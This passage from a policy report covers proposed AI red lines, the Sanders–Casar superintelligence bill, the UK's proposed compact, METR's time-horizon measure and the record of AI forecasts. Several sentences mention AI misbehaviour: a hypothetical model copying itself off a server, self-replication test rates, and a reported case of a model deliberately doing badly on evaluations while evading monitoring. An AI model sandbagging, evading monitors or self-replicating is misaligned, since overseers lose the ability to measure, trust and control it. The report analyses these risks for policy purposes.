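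A company may also find a limit on uses easier to keep than a promise to pause. The Global Call's organizers point out that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. At about the same time, it withdrew its promise to pause. Keeping the limits put one contract at risk, whereas a pause could have stopped the company from developing better models.

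However, a rule about uses does not cover a model that copies itself off a server without instructions, because nobody has put it to a forbidden use. A rule against making biological weapons may also come too late, because terrorists already ignore such laws. Only a limit on the systems themselves can stop a developer from releasing a model that would help terrorists.

Limiting AI abilities is difficult because dangerous skills are often the same as useful ones. A model that can install software and manage servers has most of what it needs to copy itself, so a strict ban on that ability would cover many coding agents. Von Wendt prefers rules about developers' decisions, such as how much compute they may use and which safety tests they must run. Some of the Global Call's examples similarly forbid the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, but not the ability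 itself. This is more practical, but it leaves room for dispute over what counts as "uncontrolled". OpenAI could argue that its release of GPT-6 Astra was controlled because the model came with classifiers and monitoring.

### The American bill and the British compact

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with a bill that would ban certain abilities outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Anyone who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

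The bill also bans systems that have any one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
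- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, since its sponsors describe today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But taken literally, a ban on AI that can deceive humans would cover almost any good chatbot. The Beijing red line on deception was narrower and covered only systems that consistently mislead their overseers about the other dangers.

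If current models have already passed a threshold, nobody has to watch for the moment of crossing, but people can still argue about the threshold's wording. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's help with research. Reason accepts that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but thinks the word "automate" leaves less room for doubt.

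The bill has not become law. Casar has said a priority for the next Congress is a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Casar thinks it might win some Republican support. The narrower bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill mentions once without defining. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that UK legislators are also seeking a ban on superintelligence.

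The British government has proposed something much less specific. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies:

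- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, which the Beijing line had already covered. But the guardrails contain no test for when people have lost control, so a government could sign the compact and still deny that any particular model had broken it. The second and third guardrails may do more good than the slogan, because incident reports and independent checks would give outsiders evidence that they now get only when companies choose to share it.

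The compact is still a proposal. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could supply the missing tests. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Even if the talks succeed, an agreement under Britain's presidency would come after the Global Call's deadline.

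## METR's time horizon and other long-running measures of AI progress

Long-running measurements track models as they improve, whereas a red line marks one point at which governments should act. The best-known measurement is METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting its chart. People who have got used to the latest models can see from it how far AI has come since 2019. But the comparison works only if the scale stays the same, and METR has changed its tasks, software and statistics since it introduced the measure in March 2025.

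### From timed tasks to one number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

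METR had skilled people attempt the tasks and recorded 2,529 hours of their work. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded, because one very slow attempt distorts this less than an ordinary mean. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, using software that let it operate a computer, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a failure.

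METR next fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR's program finds the *h* and *β* that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates.

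Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 fits these results exactly. At half an hour it gives 1 / (1 + 0.5/2) = 80%, and at eight hours it gives 1 / (1 + 8/2) = 20%. The model's 50% time horizon is therefore two hours. Its 80% time horizon comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 2 hours × 1/4 = 30 minutes

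A less consistent model with the same two-hour horizon but a *β* of 0.5 would have an 80% horizon of only 7.5 minutes. For the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

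### A doubling every seven months

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon grew from 2 seconds, for OpenAI's GPT-2, to 110 minutes, for its o3. Kwa and colleagues calculated that it had doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or about every seven months. The 80% horizon doubled at about the same rate, every 204 days. Using slightly earlier figures, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that models will take about 14 months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time.

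The rate of growth is much more certain than any one model's horizon. If METR chose unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would hardly change. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given level less than two years later than the trend predicts, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve an individual horizon.

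*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method makes a steady trend almost inevitable. It points out that METR assumes a logistic curve, mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier, and tests them on the kind of work developers are trying to improve. The argument about the curve seems overstated, because a logistic fit does not determine how many more tasks the next model will solve or when a developer will release it, so the trend could have flattened at any time.

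The point about developers is stronger. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), concedes that developers can train on almost any task a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones developers train on, which is hard. The chart may therefore show the fastest progress on the kinds of tasks developers train on most.

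### What changed when METR changed the tasks

METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat. It also moved its tests to software developed by the UK AI Security Institute. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31.

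When METR retested models after introducing new tasks, their time horizons changed. The horizon of the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

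*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, said that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and treated this as a sign that AGI could be near. The old task set already showed a doubling every 109 days since 2024, which is also about tenfold a year, so the change of tasks alone did not produce the speedup. But the new set shortened the estimated doubling time to 89 days, so the difference between the two published charts reflected both AI progress and the change of tasks.

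In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but METR (2026) showed that this figure depends heavily on choices that reasonable people could make differently. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cuts it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other plausible curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower them by another 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

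Oddly, a model's 50% time horizon can fall when the model gets better at easy tasks. When METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated, and in May it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20. It includes much longer tasks and some that need judgment, which a program can't simply mark right or wrong, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows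 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

The time horizon continued to grow on checkable tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

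### The same model beside its predecessor and beside GPT-4

Claude Opus 4.6 is the strongest model with a precise time horizon estimate from before METR warned about long horizons. It looks very different depending on which model it is compared with.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | How many times longer Opus 4.6's horizon is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | About 21,600 |
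| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | About 205 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours | |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The older models' figures predate the March correction, so the gap between the two Claude models is probably somewhat wider than the table shows. GPT-2's score comes from the original tasks.

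The two Claude models came out two and a half months apart and their confidence intervals overlap widely, so someone who compared only those two could reasonably call the improvement modest or doubt its size. But Opus 4.6's horizon is about 46 times longer than GPT-4's even if Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its confidence interval and GPT-4 is at the top of its own. Comparing a new model with a much older one shows the accumulated progress, which over three years is large relative to the measurement error.

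If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 working hours, it is more than three times as long as Opus 4.6's and nearly 700 times as long as GPT-4's. These ratios are rougher because the new estimate is based on different tasks.

### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a newcomer can attempt them without knowing a company's code or history. Real work usually depends on that knowledge, so a model with a 40-hour horizon cannot necessarily take over a week of somebody's job. When METR gave outside contractors some of its own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

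The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. The METR author reports that it was about the same in mathematics as in software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizon chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. Extending METR's series to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam instead compares horizons for the same models the companies used, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. In both comparisons, the chart's figures are converted from another index, which adds error.

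People inside a company do their own tasks faster than newcomers would. That could explain a good part of a 33-fold gap, but a 133-fold gap is harder to explain that way. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart implied. Four months is too short a period to show whether the slower growth will last, but if it does, it will be a more serious objection than the gap, because METR has always claimed more confidence in the rate of growth than in the level.

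Another approach is to keep one realistic task and change only the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave people eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This pilot used a single task, but it measures something closer to what a research manager cares about. METR could repeat the task with new models as long as there was still room to speed up the program.

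### Indexes that join many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each AI model. Suppose an old test is too easy for this year's models and a new one is too hard for models from 2023. Models released in between have useful scores on both tests, and Epoch can use those scores to estimate how much harder the new test is. It can then put the oldest and newest models on one scale, even though no single test is informative for both. The index can therefore continue after all of its original tests are saturated.

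However, the index's scores have no everyday meaning, whereas most people have some idea what it means to finish a two-hour task. Because the index estimates all the scores together, adding a benchmark can also change the scores of models released years ago. The ranking also depends on which tests the index includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra equaled Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index in November but was three points behind it on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis.

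The top score on Epoch's index does not show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The UK AI Security Institute tracks specific dangers over time. By late 2025, models had a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests. Such a rate is easier to connect to a safeguard than a general score is. But it cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot double again, and the institute will have to find harder tasks and explain how the new results relate to the old. The institute's figures have an advantage over company figures because the institute chooses the tasks and does not sell the models.

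Google DeepMind has its own index, which outsiders cannot check. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that the index had been rising steadily and that the company saw no significant speedup in its AI progress. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

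### How fixed the scale is

METR's unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, has stayed the same while nearly everything else has changed. METR is also far more open about its revisions than most companies are about changes to their safety frameworks. It still shows the old series beside the new one on its website, publishes its data and code, and explains each change, so outsiders can work out how much of an apparent speedup came from the new tasks.

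The harder problem is that old models become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Once a developer withdraws a model, METR can no longer check its score against later tasks. Developers could help cheaply by continuing to give testers access to retired models.

Even with an unchanged set of tasks, equal proportional increases in time horizon would not represent equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and allowed the relationship between human completion time and difficulty to curve. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's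 horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the 205-fold gap in the table required little improvement in capability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. On this view, whether a model was a "big leap" depends on the measure. That is a good reason to distrust claims that AI progress in general is exponential. It matters less when a tracker is used as a reference point, because the tracker still records the order of the models and what each could and could not do.

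### Whether the charts change anyone's mind

The chart has a wide audience. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says the February results changed the mood among those watching "from feverish to panicked". *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which governments use as a summary of the science. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, decided within weeks that a January prediction for 2026 had been much too cautious, largely because of the estimate for Opus 4.6.

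These are anecdotes, mostly about people who already followed AI closely. They don't show that the chart made anyone's judgment more accurate or kept it steady over several years, and a citation in a report doesn't mean the chart changed a decision. None of the company thresholds or compute laws described in earlier sections uses a time horizon as its trigger.

A fair test would show one group the newest model beside its predecessor and another group the same model beside GPT-4, then ask both how large the change was and what safeguards they would want. Researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions after several releases to find out whether the effect lasts. They would also need a group that had not seen the chart, because people also form opinions of AI by using it.

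The chart may have a weaker effect than its admirers hope. METR usually draws it on a logarithmic scale, where constant doubling looks like a straight line, and people who watch that line come to expect the next doubling. A model that lands on it seems unremarkable even though it can do tasks twice as long. In its account, Google DeepMind already treats steady growth as normal and explains only the model that exceeded it. The baseline can therefore still shift, with people judging each release against the recent rate of progress instead of against the last model.

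Some press reports already misstate the original rate. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, but Kwa and colleagues had estimated seven months. Readers of those articles would conclude that the pace has barely changed since 2025, although the published figures suggest that it has nearly doubled.

### A halt at two months

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes halting development when a model's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine learning conference. An independent body would measure the time horizon. The author concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary but cares more about having a concrete figure.

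The proposal fixes several faults in OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement. A company cannot argue for long about what "several months" of fivefold progress means if the threshold is a number that someone else measures. According to the post, OpenAI brought in outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. The proposed trigger could also come before AI research had sped up fivefold.

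A model might soon reach a time horizon of two months. METR counts 167 working hours in a month, so two months is 334 hours, about eight times the working week attributed to GPT-6 Astra. A model would reach that length around August 2027 if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2028 at the original doubling time of seven months.

The measurement is too imprecise for a decision as consequential as stopping developers. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. A rule that stopped developers when the top of the interval passed 334 hours would take effect about a year before one that waited for the bottom to pass it. The post does not specify which end to use, and that choice matters more than whether the threshold is two months or three.

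Long tasks also take a lot of work to build. Timing one person on each of 30 two-month tasks would take about 10,000 hours, four times all the human work behind the original paper, and some of those people would fail. METR could rely on estimated lengths, as it already does for most of its long tasks, but a company facing a halt would challenge the estimates. Most projects that last for months also involve other people, whereas a person or model does each of METR's original tasks alone. The METR author says it is not clear what a horizon of several years would mean.

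Developers now gain prestige from a long horizon. If a long horizon halted their work, they would have a reason to leave a model's weaknesses unfixed or to test it with poor tools. OpenAI has also found that Astra can deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection when told to evade monitoring. Because of the quirk in METR's curve, a developer could even lower the 50% horizon by making a model more reliable at easy tasks.

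A time horizon would work better as a trigger for a compulsory outside review, where a false alarm would delay a company by weeks rather than lose it its place in the market. The reviewers could then look at evidence the chart leaves out, such as how much research inside the company has sped up. Before testing the first model, the body in charge would still have to decide which tasks count, which version of the statistics to use, which end of the interval triggers the review, and how to convert the threshold when it replaces the tasks. A revision in January 2026 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% without any change to the model, and a similar revision could put a developer over a fixed threshold.

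## Forecasts and alarm conditions written down in advance

METR's chart shows what models could do on a given date, but not what anyone had expected them to do. People who want to know whether AI has progressed faster than they expected usually have to rely on memory, which shifts to fit what happened.

### Misremembered predictions

Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities estimated the chances of 15 possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the superpowers agreeing on a joint space program. As Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) report in *I Knew It Would Happen*, they went back to the students between two weeks and several months later and, without warning, asked them to recall their original probabilities, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had occurred.

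Among students whose memories erred more in one direction than the other, about three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The tendency to remember giving lower probabilities to events that had not happened was weaker and could be due to chance. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to typical answers, and it implies that a student who had given an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened would remember having said about 61%.

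Misremembering a forecast makes it hard to learn from surprises. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% will conclude that they more or less expected it. They will resolve to prepare better for events they rate at 50%, and will be unprepared again when another event they rated at 30% happens.

Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no predictions what they would have predicted before the trips. These students showed much the same bias. Writing down a number therefore does little to protect forecasters from the bias unless they go back and look at what they wrote.

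Bernstein (2016) credits this study and another by Fischhoff with starting the scientific study of hindsight bias. A review by Blank and colleagues describes a 1977 follow-up on factual knowledge. People who had just learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, not China, remembered having been more confident of that than they had been. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a consistent but modest effect, averaging about 0.4 standard deviations. *Hindsight bias*, a forum post that draws on Fischhoff's work, recommends writing predictions down in advance.

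### Whether anything can serve as an alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign of approaching AGI will be clear enough for everyone to recognize. The essay discusses a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Students sitting alone usually reported it, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke seldom did. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only tells people about a fire but also lets them leave without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent for AGI because, after each advance, some respected experts would still say that AGI was decades away. Anyone who acted would therefore have to do so before there was agreement.

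Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often ignore real fire alarms. She also doubted that fear of embarrassment explains most inaction. Many ordinary things can make it easier to act, such as mounting evidence, a public statement by experts, or one person willing to speak first.

So far, Yudkowsky has been right that no single event would settle the argument. But OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August 2026 gave one company a reason to tighten its security, though it didn't commit any other developer to anything. This is closer to Grace's view that partial alarms can influence some people but not everyone.

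In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to choose warning signs. Experts list the abilities that AI would need before some feared outcome became possible, then draw arrows from each ability to those it would help bring about. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", since several others may follow soon after it. Pistillo has a similar aim in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), which proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list of "precursory" abilities for all companies to use. Both proposals depend on experts knowing which abilities lead to which, and AI has often developed in an unexpected order. By late 2026 it was solving famous problems in mathematics, while a model from the previous year could do only about two minutes' worth of the task of making coffee.

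In December 2024, Karnofsky drew up a list of "tripwires" by working backward from the harm an AI ability could cause. Companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He did not blame them, since thorough research could have delayed their policies for years, but he stated his own criteria. The ability had to be one that might appear fairly soon, and safeguards against it had to be hard to build, since companies can adopt easy ones right away. Without safeguards, the ability had to carry a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defenses after the first incidents.

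He proposed a demanding test for each ability. The table covers five of the six.

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert on making a chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs try harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help |
| Raising a mid-level state weapons program to the standard of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise try tasks that normally need a leading expert |
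| Raising a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the best intelligence services | Hackers of that level attack organizations that have agreed to take part |
| Finding valuable new software flaws much faster | Researchers who hunt for flaws get early access, and testers see whether they find more |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Campaign experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |

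The remaining ability is automating AI research, or speeding it up dramatically compared with 2022–2024. Karnofsky thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was weaker than for some of the others, because he found the likely damage hard to estimate. People could also agree that a model had reached the persuasion tripwire and still not know whether to tighten the rules or relax them. If a company forbids political persuasion, only people who break the rules will benefit from a persuasive model, so the best response might be to allow it for everyone.

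### Predicted and actual progress

Numerical forecasts are easier to check than tripwires. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

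| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters expected too much of green technology. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasters were not simply cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

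A survey about AI progress during 2025 produced better forecasts, but a panel that the institute set up that summer did worse. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its second round, *Wave 2* (2025), covered AI in science and collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd is a panel member and includes his own forecasts, which predicted faster progress than most on the two benchmarks below. The survey figures come mainly from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

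| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Survey median | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Survey median | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Survey median | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Survey | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
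| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most of the panel | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Panel's superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On FrontierMath, the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for the end of 2026. Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that scores tend to multiply early on. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

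AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly all forecasters. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. LEAP's experts thought it more likely than not that AI would at least substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

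Other scorecards make forecasters look too optimistic. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as misses, including one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But five is a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. The code prediction may have been only somewhat early, since Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic by June 2026. That would fit Todd's rule of thumb that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months.

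### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The most detailed public forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It gives dates and figures for how AI takes over coding, then research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the first year of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. They had predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four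 months later than predicted.

Forecasters who grade themselves can choose a flattering method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their results by category, though averaging every prediction separately would have given a higher figure, 75%. Reassuringly, they mentioned the higher figure but preferred the lower one. A grade can also depend heavily on whether the original forecast is kept. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

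The authors found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted, but the gap came mainly from lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Writing down a forecast can't prevent this kind of revision when the starting value is an estimate, but it does make the revision visible.

Press accounts added to the confusion by treating the scenario as a confident prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes the authors' reply, in January 2026, that they had never been confident of that. Todd explains that the scenario showed the authors' mode, the course of events they thought most likely. It came earlier than their median, the date by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive.

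By late January, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could take over all coding had moved later, to 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened slightly again.

The largest change came in November, after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study, reading internal data and interviewing staff. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR's best estimate of the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests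 were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. The public version of the report leaves out the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speedup.

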